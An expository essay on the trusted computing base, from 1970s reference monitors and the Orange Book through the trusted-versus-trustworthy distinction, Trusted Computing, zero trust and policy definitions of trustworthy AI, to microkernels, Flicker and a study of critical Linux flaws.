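# Minimizing trusted assumptions and the trusted computing base, from computer security to AI safety

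## What is a trusted computing base?

The trusted computing base of a system, or trusted base for short, is everything that has to work correctly for the system's security policy to hold. The term comes from work on shared military computers in the 1970s. Security engineers still use it when they list what a system's security depends on, then try to remove items from the list and check the ones that remain. One can make the same list for a scheme meant to keep an AI system safe, though some of the largest items on it are hard to inspect.

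A security policy states what a system must prevent or guarantee. Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* sorts what people want from such policies into secrecy (who gets to read information), integrity (who gets to change it), availability (whether the service is there when needed) and accountability (who did what). Calling a system "secure" without naming a policy means very little, since a machine may keep secrets well but crash often.

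A component or person is trusted if their failure can break the security policy. *Security Fundamentals* (Heiser, 2025) gives the hardware, the operating system and the system administrator as examples. They are trusted even on a badly run machine, because a trusted component or person need not be trustworthy, meaning that they deserve to be relied on.

A trust assumption is a premise that a security argument depends on. It can be about a component, a person or the world. Heiser's example is that staff with top-secret clearance will not copy top-secret text into a window meant for unclassified material. Trusting any component means assuming at least that it works. Other assumptions are not about any component, such as the assumption that nobody has found a fast way to break a particular cipher.

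### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It usually either cleared every user for the most secret material on the machine or bought separate machines, and both were expensive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a specialist panel's report on how to do better, suggested that a solution might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running the computers that handled classified data.

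The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs to take over the operating system, the software that controls the machine and shares its resources among users. Teams of testers had been trying to break into existing systems this way, and as far as the panel knew, every team had succeeded. Anderson argued that if a team found no way in, the system's security would still be unknown.

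The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Picture a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file, device or program they might want to use. Each cell holds the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempted access against that table, and Anderson set three requirements for anyone building one:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the checker, the checks are worthless.
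- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the checks for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements too.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests that someone can show to be complete. Security rests on this mechanism, so there has to be a way of finding out that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as a reference monitor either. With its supporting software, it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers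 had already broken in, which showed that it could be tampered with. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every commercial system then on sale.

The remark about exempted programs mattered most for later work. Engineers built reference monitors as "security kernels", small cores inside an operating system, hoping that once they proved the kernel secure, no other software could affect security. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used the example of printing to show why this did not work. Military policy forbids a program to read material above its clearance and, to stop leaks, to write to anything below it. The program that queues print jobs has to run at the highest level because it must read everybody's files. The waiting files stay at their owners' levels so that the owners can check on their jobs. The queue program should delete each file once it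 has been printed, but deleting a lower-level file counts as writing to a lower level, so the kernel blocks it.

Designers got round this by letting the queue program, backup programs and parts of the network software break the rule, and they called these programs trusted processes. Rushby's trusted computing base consists of the kernel and the trusted processes, so verifying the kernel alone establishes rather little. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, had defined it in much the same way two years earlier. Rushby's worst example was a device for passing messages between a secret system and a less secret one. Its kernel let messages pass only to the more secret system, so every message in the other direction had to go through exempted code, and verifying that code took far more resources than the builders had planned. Designers could instead move such jobs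 into the kernel, but Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that kernels which perform all the trusted functions tend to be large, complex and unstructured.

The US Department of Defense (1985) made the idea official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first issued in 1983 and generally known as the Orange Book. The criteria graded commercial computers that would handle sensitive information. In the chapter *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, the term "trusted computing base" covers whatever does the checking, whether that is a kernel, a filter in front of the machine or the entire system. This broadened the idea, because every system that enforces a policy has a trusted base, even if nobody designed a kernel for it, and in some systems that base is very large. When a manufacturer had added security to a finished product, the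 base spread over much of the system and nobody could analyse it thoroughly, so the product received one of the lower grades.

### Two definitions compared

The Orange Book's glossary defines the trusted computing base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and software, which together are responsible for enforcing a security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines it as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security.

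The Orange Book rightly defines the base relative to a policy, but the word "responsible" in its definition is ambiguous. Suppose a webcam's driver loads into the operating system with full privileges. The driver isn't responsible for enforcing the policy, but a bug in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The rationale chapter resolves the ambiguity by requiring designers to ensure that anything they exclude from the base need not be trusted, and by that test the driver is part of the base. The definition also leaves out administrators. Yet according to the glossary, correct enforcement depends on them entering the right data, such as each user's clearance, as well as on the mechanisms in the base.

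Lampson and colleagues' definition covers the webcam driver, since security plainly depends on it, but it has other gaps. It doesn't say which policy "security" refers to. It calls the base "small", which is desirable but not required, since a base of ten million lines still counts. It also includes only hardware and software, although in *Computer Security in the Real World* Lampson later added setup information, meaning the permissions, passwords and group memberships that determine what the programs allow.

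### One server, two policies

That essay also shows that the trusted base depends on the policy. In its example, an office network's policy allows staff to visit websites but forbids any other internet service and any connection from outside. The trusted base is then just the firewall, which filters the traffic, and its settings. If the policy also forbids running software from the internet on the office machines, the browsers and their settings join the base, even though the network is the same.

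A slightly larger example shows how far the list can run. A photography club keeps a photo-sharing site on one computer in a locked cupboard at its clubhouse. Members upload pictures, publish a few and keep the rest private. The machine runs a web application, a database of accounts and a program that makes thumbnails, and one volunteer looks after it all. Take first the policy "no user can read another's files", meaning the private ones. The trusted base includes:

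- the whole web application. Perhaps twenty lines compare the person asking with the owner of the picture, but the rest of the code has the same access to the folder and could hand out anything in it.
- the operating system, along with any other program that runs with full privileges.
- the records of who owns which picture, the permissions on the folder, and the line of web-server configuration that stops strangers from fetching files directly by guessing an address.
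- the processor and memory, which keep one program out of another's data.
- the volunteer, and anyone who has learned the volunteer's password.
- the lock on the cupboard and the drawer with the backup drive in it, unless the club has encrypted its disks.
- the members' email providers, because the site sends out password-reset links by email.
- the companies that certify to browsers that a site is genuine, since a false certificate would help an impostor to collect passwords.
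- each member's own phone or laptop, as far as that member's pictures are concerned.

Now take the policy "the site stays online". The list becomes:

- the application, the database, the operating system and the hardware, this time because they can crash.
- the clubhouse's electricity and internet connection.
- the registration of the site's name, and whoever remembers to pay for it each year.
- the volunteer, who has to be reachable when something stops.
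- the thumbnail program, if it is able to fill the memory or the disk.
- the premise that nobody will send more requests than one small computer can answer. Lampson notes that most attacks on availability work by overload.

The list for keeping the site online leaves out the email providers and the members' phones. It also leaves out the accuracy of the ownership records, because a site that shows everyone's private pictures to everybody is still online. It includes electricity, which the secrecy list does not, because an unplugged server leaks nothing over the network. The two policies can also conflict. A spare server in a member's garage would help keep the site online, but it would add a machine, a lock and a household to the things that must not fail if the pictures are to stay private.

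Much of both lists is not code, which the early writers knew and set aside. Nibaldi excluded administrative, physical and personnel measures from her specification, and Anderson noted that the reference monitor presupposes reliable identification of users, physical protection, protected communications and working hardware. This was a sensible division of labour for people specifying operating systems, but it is a mistake to read the specification's list as complete. Lampson mentions a large company where more than half the database servers had a blank administrator password, a vulnerability that correct code would not fix, and he remarks that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way to break in. Heiser defines the base as the set of all trusted entities, including the administrator, and that wider definition is the useful one for judging whether a policy will hold.

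The club also wrote almost none of what it depends on, as is normal. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Database Management System Interpretation of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1991) describes the problem this creates for evaluators. They have to judge the security of the whole system, but different organisations produce its parts, and at the time there was no widely accepted way to assess the parts separately and combine the results.

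### Why the rest may misbehave

The thumbnail program is left off the secrecy list only because of how the volunteer has set it up. Image files are complicated, and a malicious picture might take over the program that shrinks it. If that program had the application's access to the folder, the attacker could then read every photograph, so the program would belong on the list. It can stay off the list if the operating system gives it one picture at a time, with no network and no other files, lets it write a single thumbnail that only the picture's owner can see, and wipes it clean after each job. An attacker who took over the program could then only spoil that thumbnail. The program is no better written than before, but the operating system, which was already on the list, prevents it from reaching anyone else's pictures.

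Rushby took this separation further with an idealised design in which each user has a private, physically isolated machine with one dedicated line to a shared file server. Users can run any program, even a hostile one, because a program can reach another user's data only through the server. Only the file server needs to be trusted, and it runs a single program with a single purpose.

Lampson and colleagues found that separating the search for evidence from the checking of it also keeps components out of the base. Deciding whether to grant a request may involve searching databases and talking to distant machines, but a very simple procedure can check that the resulting evidence justifies the access. If the evidence consists of digitally signed statements, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which others can verify, the disk that stored them and the network that carried them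 don't need to be reliable, because a corrupted statement fails the check. The checking procedure, the encryption and the keys stay in the base, but the databases and the distant servers' storage can be left out.

They then qualify their definition, writing that it is "not quite true" that parts outside the base can fail without affecting security. If the disk loses a signed statement, for example, someone who should have access will not get it. They instead require a system to be fail-secure, meaning that when an untrusted part fails, the system may refuse a request it should have granted but never grants one it should have refused. This is enough for a secrecy or integrity policy, but under an availability policy the refusal is itself a breach, so the disk belongs in the trusted base.

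### A shorter list, with entries someone can check

In the lecture slides *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, Lampson (2006) advises keeping a trusted base small and simple and validating each component carefully.

The photography club could shorten its secrecy list by confining the thumbnail program as described, or by moving the code that fetches private pictures into a small separate program, so that the code for page layouts and comment boxes no longer has access to the folder. It could also encrypt the backup drive, which would replace the drawer on the list with the encryption key. For the highest ratings in the Orange Book, the Department of Defense required manufacturers to put significant engineering effort into simplifying the base and removing everything not critical to protection. However, an entry can come off the list only if its failure would not break the policy.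 The volunteer can still copy the folder, so they belong on the list even though the document is about software.

Heiser asks that assumptions be clearly identified and verifiable, and the club's entries vary widely in how well they can be checked. A competent programmer can read the twenty lines that compare owners in a few minutes. A script can log in every night as one member, ask for another member's pictures and raise an alarm if it gets them, which tests the settings as well as the code. The operating system is too large for the club to examine, though a few very small kernels come with mathematical proofs. Nobody can test the volunteer's future honesty, or the care that a dozen email providers take with their own staff, but the club can at least write those assumptions down. Lampson and colleagues point out that when something goes wrong, a record of the assumptions lets one work out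 which of them failed and change it.

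## How does "trusted" differ from "trustworthy", and what does "trusted AI" mean?

The photography club's volunteer is trusted because they hold the password, and they would still be trusted if they turned out to be a thief. Security engineers take their definitions of the two terms from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted system or component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy one is one that won't fail.

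Suppose someone sees an NSA employee in an airport toilet stall, selling a Chinese diplomat the secret keys that unlock encrypted messages. Unless his superiors arranged the sale, he is trusted but not trustworthy. The agency's secrets depended on him before anyone saw him, and would have depended on him just as much if he had been honest.

Read literally, "won't fail" is a standard nobody meets, and it is stricter than the agency needs. Its employee can be late, rude and bad with money without endangering any keys. In practice, a trustworthy component is one that won't fail in a way that breaks the policy, and one can ask for evidence of that.

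Whether something is trusted depends on how the rest of the system relies on it, and whether it is trustworthy depends on what it is like. Either can therefore occur without the other:

- The twenty lines of the club's web application that compare the person asking with the picture's owner are trusted. Once a competent programmer has read them and found no mistake, there is good reason to call them trustworthy as well.
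- The employee selling keys is trusted and not trustworthy.
- An honest cook in the NSA canteen, who never comes near a key, is trustworthy and not trusted.
- The club's thumbnail program, once the volunteer has confined it, is neither.

Of the four, the employee is the problem. The agency can try to hire more honest people and watch them more closely. It can also depend less on each of them, for instance by requiring two people to be present whenever anyone copies a key. The employee would then need an accomplice to steal a key, even though he is no more honest than before.

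An engineer who labels a component "trusted" is therefore recording a liability. A fault, bribe or break-in there would defeat the security policy, and the label doesn't indicate how likely that is. Sales brochures use the word as praise. In a large company, a "trusted system" may just be one that nobody will be fired for buying, or one that an insurer has agreed to cover.

### Trusted by whom, and against whom?

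The computer industry once had a public quarrel over the word "trusted". In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. Its members wanted a small security chip in every PC. The chip holds secret keys, records which software the machine has started, and can withhold a key unless that record matches an expected one. It can also sign a copy of the record for a remote computer to check, a process called attestation. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to use such hardware to add a protected area to Windows, where chosen programs could run without being accessible to anything else on the machine or to its owner.

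The same chip can protect a laptop's owner or restrict her. When she encrypts her laptop, the chip releases the disk key only if her usual software has started, and she trusts it to keep her files from a thief. When a film company sends a film to the laptop, the chip releases the film's key only to an approved player that makes no copies. The company trusts the chip to stop the laptop's owner, who is the adversary in this case, from copying the film.

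Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, attacked the plan in a 2002 essay, *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, and renamed it "treacherous computing". He objected that the machine would follow instructions from companies elsewhere over those of its owner. In one of his examples, a boss emails an employee a risky order and the message becomes unreadable after a few weeks, so the employee can't produce it when the order goes wrong. Microsoft replied that owners could leave Palladium switched off, but that option helps them little if the film company, and perhaps one day a bank, will deal only with machines that have it on.

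Stallman's objection gets stronger as the chip gets more trustworthy, because a more reliable chip enforces the film company's policy more reliably. In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override", which would let somebody sitting at the machine have it sign a false record of its software. The laptop's owner would keep her protection against thieves and remote attackers, but the film company would lose its protection against her. Schoen intended that loss, which supporters of Trusted Computing saw as a defect. Microsoft later dropped most of Palladium, but the chip survived, and Windows 11 requires one.

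Calling a component "trusted" is thus short for saying who trusts it, what they trust it to do, and against whom. The industry's name for its project did not specify any of these.

The term "zero trust" leaves out just as much. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the approach in 2020 in SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. Many organisations had trusted any machine inside the office network, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move freely through it. Under zero trust, being on the network is not enough for a machine to be trusted. The system decides on each request separately, based on who is asking, the state of their device and what they want to reach.

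NIST's zero trust design drops the assumption that the inside of the network is safe, but it still trusts a good deal. One component decides on requests and another enforces the decisions, so an attacker who controls the first can let in anybody. Both rely on a register of users, reports about devices and rules written by administrators, any of which can be wrong. A thief with an employee's credentials may look exactly like the employee, and NIST lists stolen credentials among the threats to the design. Access also tends to cover more than a single file. NIST compares the area behind a checkpoint to an airport departure lounge, where everyone counts as screened and nobody checks again. Engineers should try to make that area small. The result is close to the 1972 reference monitor applied to a whole network. Its trusted base is still substantial, but it is smaller and easier to write down.

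### What policymakers mean by trustworthy AI

Writers on AI policy mostly prefer "trustworthy" to "trusted", which sounds like progress. The term spread largely through the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. According to the group, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. The group listed seven requirements, which come to roughly this:

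- People keep control of the system and can oversee it.
- It works dependably, resists attack and has a fallback for when something goes wrong.
- It protects personal data, and its makers look after the quality of the data it uses.
- Users can find out how it works and can tell that they are dealing with a machine.
- It treats people without unfair bias and is accessible to all of them.
- It does right by society and the environment.
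- Somebody answers for its effects, and people it harms can get redress.

The EU's AI Act turns much of this into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) takes a working definition of trustworthiness from the Act, treating it as correct functioning. On this definition, a system is trustworthy in a context of use if it keeps meeting explicit requirements there.

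NIST's 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* has a similar list, in which trustworthy systems are valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The shortest definition is in the 2022 international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

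A security engineer would recognise "verifiable", since it requires evidence. "Stakeholders' expectations" is harder to use, because the laptop's owner and the film company are both stakeholders in the same chip and expect opposite things of it. A security policy settles whose expectations count before anyone checks whether the chip meets them.

The European and American lists are further from the security sense. They cover qualities that any decent system should have, and NIST expects organisations to balance them against one another according to the use. A security policy is narrower and names particular failures to rule out. The lists also don't identify what depends on the system. An app that suggests recipes could satisfy every item and still be trusted with almost nothing, while a patient's life might depend on a spreadsheet formula for insulin doses that satisfies hardly any of them.

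It is also unclear what is supposed to have these qualities. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, point out that the European group never defined trustworthiness and applied the term sometimes to the technology and sometimes to the organisations that build, use and regulate it. They compare this to the mistake of assuming that trusting a prison system means trusting a prisoner. The distinction matters for a trusted base because a software model and the company that runs it fail in different ways and need different checks.

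Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer one way to make the lists usable. They define trust in an AI system as trust that it will keep to a particular "contract", meaning a behaviour the user expects of it. Each European requirement can supply one or more contracts. They want each contract to be explicit and tied to a context. A model that sorts medical samples may do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on unusual ones, so "it classifies samples correctly" is too vague to serve as a contract. An explicit contract is close to a security policy, but it doesn't specify an adversary unless someone adds one.

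### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think AI should not be called "trusted" or "trustworthy" at all. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, starts with trust between people. Someone who trusts another person is confident that they will do something, believes them competent to do it and is vulnerable if they don't. All of this could also be true of someone using an AI system. But a person who trusts can also feel betrayed, and on most philosophical accounts they expect the other to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. When something people merely rely on fails, such as a lift, they normally feel disappointed rather than betrayed. Ryan concludes that AI can be reliable and that people can rely on it, but that it can be neither trusted nor trustworthy, because it has no goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible.

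He also has a practical worry that calling a self-driving car trustworthy may make it easier for its manufacturer to blame the car after a crash. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) summarises a related argument that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson made in 2018. She argued that trust holds only between peers, which people and AI systems are not, and that since investigators can trace an AI system's failures to the people who built and ran it, those people should be held to account. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European expert group and then called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)," he wrote, and he described the trustworthy-AI story as a marketing narrative that industry had invented.

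None of this applies to the security sense of "trusted". Engineers have called kernels, locks and firewalls trusted for half a century without attributing good intentions to them. They mean what Ryan calls reliance, with the added condition that the component's failure would break a security policy.

Ryan's account of motive is still useful to security engineers, because a motive shows what would make good behaviour stop. He borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan argues that they can rely on the employer but that he isn't trustworthy. A security engineer might call him trustworthy while the sanctions hold, and would then add the sanctions to the list of assumptions.

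Braun, Bleher and Hummel defend the term "trustworthy AI", arguing that philosophers' idea of trust is too narrow, since people trust artificial limbs, guide dogs and institutions. Freiman largely accepts the criticism of the term but expects it to change nothing. The term is already in policy documents around the world, and he thinks scholars who try to correct everyone's usage are wasting scarce effort. He wants them to ask instead whether the people and institutions behind AI deserve trust, and who has power over whom. He is probably right about usage, but someone buying a product labelled "trustworthy" still has no better idea of what the label covers.

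Jacovi and Miller's account is more useful to the buyer. It separates trust, the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, the system's ability to keep the contract. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. To test this, an experimenter measures how much people trust a system, secretly makes the system better or worse, and measures again. If trust doesn't change, something other than trustworthiness was producing it. Their example is an attractive interface. Well-funded companies tend to build both good interfaces and good models, but users who trust a model for its interface will keep trusting it after the model gets worse. On this account, a person's trust can be unwarranted even when the system works perfectly.

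Their definition is narrower than the engineers' in one respect, because it counts something as trust only if the user perceives a risk. In the security sense, people can trust something without ever having thought about it. The members of the photography club trust their email providers to keep their pictures private, though probably none of them has noticed. The purpose of listing the trusted base is to identify unnoticed dependencies like this one.

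Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", but a system's reliability doesn't show what kinds of errors it makes. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a cancer doctor who is right about chemotherapy 950 times in 1,000 and an AI system that is right 990 times. They deny that the better score settles whom to believe in a particular case, because machine-learning models make errors of a kind that people don't. In one experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could hardly see the change, and a model labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. The doctor's 50 mistakes may be close calls that a colleague would catch, while the system's 10 may be bizarre ones that nobody is looking out for. The security definition already allows for this, since it concerns whether a failure breaks the policy and not only how often failures happen.

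### Healthy distrust, and trust in what surrounds the model

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict its customers' illnesses and sets their premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement, but a customer still has reason to distrust it because the company earns more when the system overestimates the risk. "Healthy distrust" is a careful or negative stance towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting, based partly on reasoning and partly on a feeling that something isn't right. The customer distrusts the insurer's use of the system as much as the software, so improving the software may not remove the distrust. As with the laptop and the film company, the two parties want different things from the system, even if the certificate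 is accurate.

Paaßen and colleagues also recognise that distrusting one thing means trusting another. A doctor who overrules an AI diagnosis is trusting her own experience. They suggest comparing forms of distrust by what each requires people to trust. This is good advice for security engineers too, because a check on a component is only as reliable as whatever performs it. They acknowledge that many people lack the knowledge to distrust well, and that somebody applying for welfare may have to accept a system's result whatever they think of it. They also concede that distrust can delay useful systems, but judge the delay worthwhile given how often AI systems have discriminated or been used for surveillance. A reader who expects large benefits from AI could disagree.

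Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. Most used "trustworthy" to mean that a system consistently does what it should and nothing else. They disagreed about how to achieve this. Some watched results in use, some relied on staged testing, and some accepted a margin of error and monitored for drift. Others practised what the paper calls containment-based trust, in which engineers treat the model as untrusted and trust the architecture around it. The leader of a national digital platform said that its language model never receives raw personal data, because other software masks the data first. A telecoms architect wanted one AI system to generate code and a separate one to guard against its mistakes, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only testers of their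 own work.

How much the platform's trusted base has changed depends on the policy. If the policy is that personal data stays secret, the masking software is now trusted and the model may no longer need to be. If the policy is that citizens get correct answers, the model is still trusted. Bosch and colleagues consider the main limitation of the arrangement to be the cost of duplicate models and extra infrastructure. Their evidence comes from eighteen people describing their own organisations, so it shows how practitioners think about trust but not how often containment holds. A later section discusses whether a design can really leave an AI model outside the trusted base.

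### One claim of "trusted AI"

Suppose a company offers a hospital "trusted AI for discharge letters". The assistant uses a patient's notes to draft a letter to the family doctor, and a hospital doctor signs it. No one can check the company's description unless it says what the hospital is relying on the assistant to do. For example, the hospital might rely on it to include every drug allergy from the notes in the letter, and to never let a patient's notes leave the hospital.

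These are separate policies with separate trusted bases. For the allergies, the base includes the model, the software that fetches the notes and whoever typed them. If the company is counting on the doctor to catch omissions, it has to say so, because it is assuming that a tired doctor at the end of a shift will check the draft against the notes. For secrecy, the base includes the computers that run the model and the people who administer them. The company also has to say who the notes are protected from, because a promise about outside hackers does not cover its own staff, who might want to use the notes to train the next model.

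Suppose the company claims that the assistant omits an allergy in fewer than one letter in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a run of 3,000 letters without an omission would still happen about one time in twenty. Such a run would therefore support the claim at the usual 95 percent level, but 300 letters would be too few. Even the larger test depends on conditions that Jacovi and Miller set out: the test letters were marked correctly, they resemble the hospital's own, the hospital's letters don't change much over time, and the test measures what the company promised. For example, a test on short surgical notes is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle elderly patients with thirty-page files.

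The company would also have to name a version. Ferrario and Hatherley describe how, after an update, the same notes can produce a different letter without users being able to tell why. A lawful update that is too small to need a new assessment under the AI Act may still change how much a doctor should rely on the draft. They propose telling users only about changes that cross a set threshold, because notices about every change would go unread.

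The last thing to state is who is accountable for a missed allergy, which was Ryan's and Bryson's concern. The assistant can't be held accountable. If the contract makes the signing doctor responsible for every omission, the company is asking the hospital to trust its product without taking responsibility for those omissions itself, and the hospital should know that before it buys.

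## Does a smaller trusted base make a system safer?

Lampson's advice to keep the trusted base small is based on the expectations that less code contains fewer mistakes and that people can check it more thoroughly. Security engineers accepted both for decades without measuring much. The available evidence mostly supports them for operating systems, but much of it comes from people who build small kernels, and the most direct study is a judgement about a system that nobody has built.

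### Three ways to shrink a base

The kernel, the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, can bypass every check on the machine. In Linux, Windows and macOS it also contains the file system, the network software and the drivers, which are the programs that operate each device, and engineers call such a kernel monolithic. Every driver in it, like the webcam driver described earlier, belongs to the trusted base, even for programs that never use the device.

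Most services don't need the privileged mode, so a designer can shrink this base by running them as ordinary programs. The file system and each driver become separate programs, and the processor's memory protection keeps them apart. Only a microkernel stays in the privileged mode. It controls access to memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. To read a file, an application sends a message to the file-system program, which sends back the contents. The designer also confines each program, as the photography club's volunteer confined the thumbnail program, so an attacker who takes over a driver controls one device and little more. Each application now depends only on the microkernel and the services it uses.

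The same approach works inside a single program. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to distant machines. It needs high privileges to open sessions for other users, but it must read data from strangers before it knows who they are. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described splitting it into two processes. One has few rights and handles everything that arrives over the network, while the other is privileged, monitors the first and decides whether the login succeeded. According to OpenSSH's notes, the first process runs in an empty directory until the user has logged in, so a stranger who takes it over finds little to steal. Provos and colleagues reported that the split protects against known flaws in earlier versions, including some discovered after they built it. The flaws discovered later are good evidence that the split works, because the researchers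 could not have designed it around them.

Both methods leave a kernel in the base. McCune, Parno and colleagues (2008), in *Flicker*, removed even that, for one routine at a time. Suppose a server has to check a password without letting its own operating system see it:

1. The programmer cuts out the code that handles the password and attaches it to a small core supplied by Flicker.
2. The operating system, which may be hostile, loads this block into memory, saves its own state and pauses.
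3. A special processor instruction switches off interrupts, debugging and other devices' access to that memory. It also sends the block to the machine's security chip, which records a fingerprint of it.
4. The routine does its work. The core then erases the secrets from memory and changes the chip's record, so that later software can't pass itself off as the routine.
5. The operating system resumes.

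The user's computer encrypts the password so that only this routine can decrypt it. The chip protects the decryption key the same way it protects the disk key of an encrypted laptop, so if a hostile operating system loads a different routine at step 2, the chip will not release the key. The user's computer can also request attestation before sending anything.

### How much smaller is it?

The reductions are large. seL4, a microkernel whose developers have proved that its code matches its specification, is a few thousand times smaller than Linux. The figures below come from McCune and colleagues, from *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018), and from Heiser's talk *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (2025) and article *seL4* (2026).

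| Code | Lines | Date of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel | 60 to 65 million | 2016 | Biggs and colleagues |
| Linux kernel | 26 million | 2018 | Biggs and colleagues |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | 2025 | Heiser |
| Xen, which runs several operating systems on one machine | almost 50,000 | 2008 | McCune and colleagues |
| seL4 | 9,000 | 2018 | Biggs and colleagues |
| seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 | 2026 | Heiser |
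| Flicker, at its smallest | under 250 | 2008 | McCune and colleagues |

Linux's total includes drivers for thousands of devices that any one machine lacks, so a running kernel contains far fewer lines. Flicker's 250 lines are a minimum that doesn't include code for any useful task. The password routine also needs cryptography, memory management and code to communicate with the security chip. Based on the module sizes that McCune and colleagues list, these bring the total to about 4,400 lines, not counting the routine's own logic. That is still less than a tenth the size of Xen.

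### The study of critical Linux flaws

Biggs, Lee and Heiser assessed how many serious Linux flaws a microkernel would have prevented. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public catalogue rated critical (a severity score of at least 9 out of 10) as of late 2017. They then imagined an operating system that offered everything Linux does but was built on the seL4 microkernel, running a bug-free application that needed network access, file storage and a display. For each flaw, they asked what an attacker could still do to that application, assuming the worst case. Two of them judged each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements.

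Three flaws came with too little information to judge. The other 112 divided as follows:

- A microkernel design alone would have removed the danger to the application from 33 (29 percent). One was a mistake in a driver for wireless gadgets, which let an attacker's message overwrite kernel memory. On a microkernel it could have harmed only the driver.
- Another 12 (11 percent) lay in work that any kernel must do itself, such as managing memory. Biggs and colleagues counted these as removed only if the microkernel was formally verified, as seL4 is.
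- For 19 (17 percent), the attacker could still have shut down a service but not read or altered the application's data.
- For 43 (38 percent), the attacker could still have read or altered some data, but would not have controlled the whole machine.
- The remaining 5 (4 percent) would have been as bad as before. One, in a touchscreen driver, let an attacker replace the software that starts before the kernel does.

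A verified microkernel would therefore have removed 40 percent of the flaws, and 96 percent would no longer have been critical.

Biggs and colleagues allow an uncertainty of about nine percentage points because the sample is small, but that margin doesn't cover mistakes of judgement. They did all the judging themselves, Heiser's group developed seL4, and they don't report how often the two judges disagreed. Some of the judgements were also close. One file-system flaw could expose every stored file, but the files would be useless to an attacker if the application had encrypted them with a key the file system couldn't reach. The paper's discussion puts this flaw in the group of 19, while its table of results puts it in the group of 43. Moving one flaw barely changes the totals, but it shows how much depends on the application being designed not to trust the system beneath it. Biggs and colleagues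 concede that most current applications aren't designed that way.

An assessment made on paper also counts only the flaws that a new design removes. The imaginary system would need its own file system, network software and drivers. Programmers would make new mistakes in those and in the messages between them, and attackers would look for these mistakes as the old ones became less useful. Measuring the net effect would require building the system, putting it into wide use and counting its flaws for several years. The study is good evidence that a microkernel would limit the damage from the kinds of mistakes Linux programmers make, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

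### Are lines of code the right thing to count?

Lines of code are only a proxy for danger. The estimates that Biggs and colleagues cite range from 0.5 to 6 faults per thousand lines, a twelvefold difference, so a careful team can write a program several times longer than a careless team's with fewer faults. Comparing a 9,000-line kernel with a 12,000-line one by size alone is therefore almost meaningless. A size difference of a thousandfold or more does matter, because it far exceeds the variation in fault rates. At the most optimistic rate, Linux's 26 million lines would contain about 13,000 faults and a 10,000-line microkernel about five.

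A small component can still contain a subtle flaw, and a few flaws may be enough for an attacker when everything depends on that component. Heiser himself points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, commercial operating systems built on microkernels. He replies that small size makes a thorough check feasible. The effort of proving a kernel correct grows roughly with the square of the size of its specification, so ten times the size means about a hundred times the work. For this reason, *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, calls a proof for Linux "completely out of the question". Easier checking seems to me the stronger argument for a small base, but somebody has to do the checking. If nobody has examined a short routine, its only advantage is that it has fewer places for a mistake.

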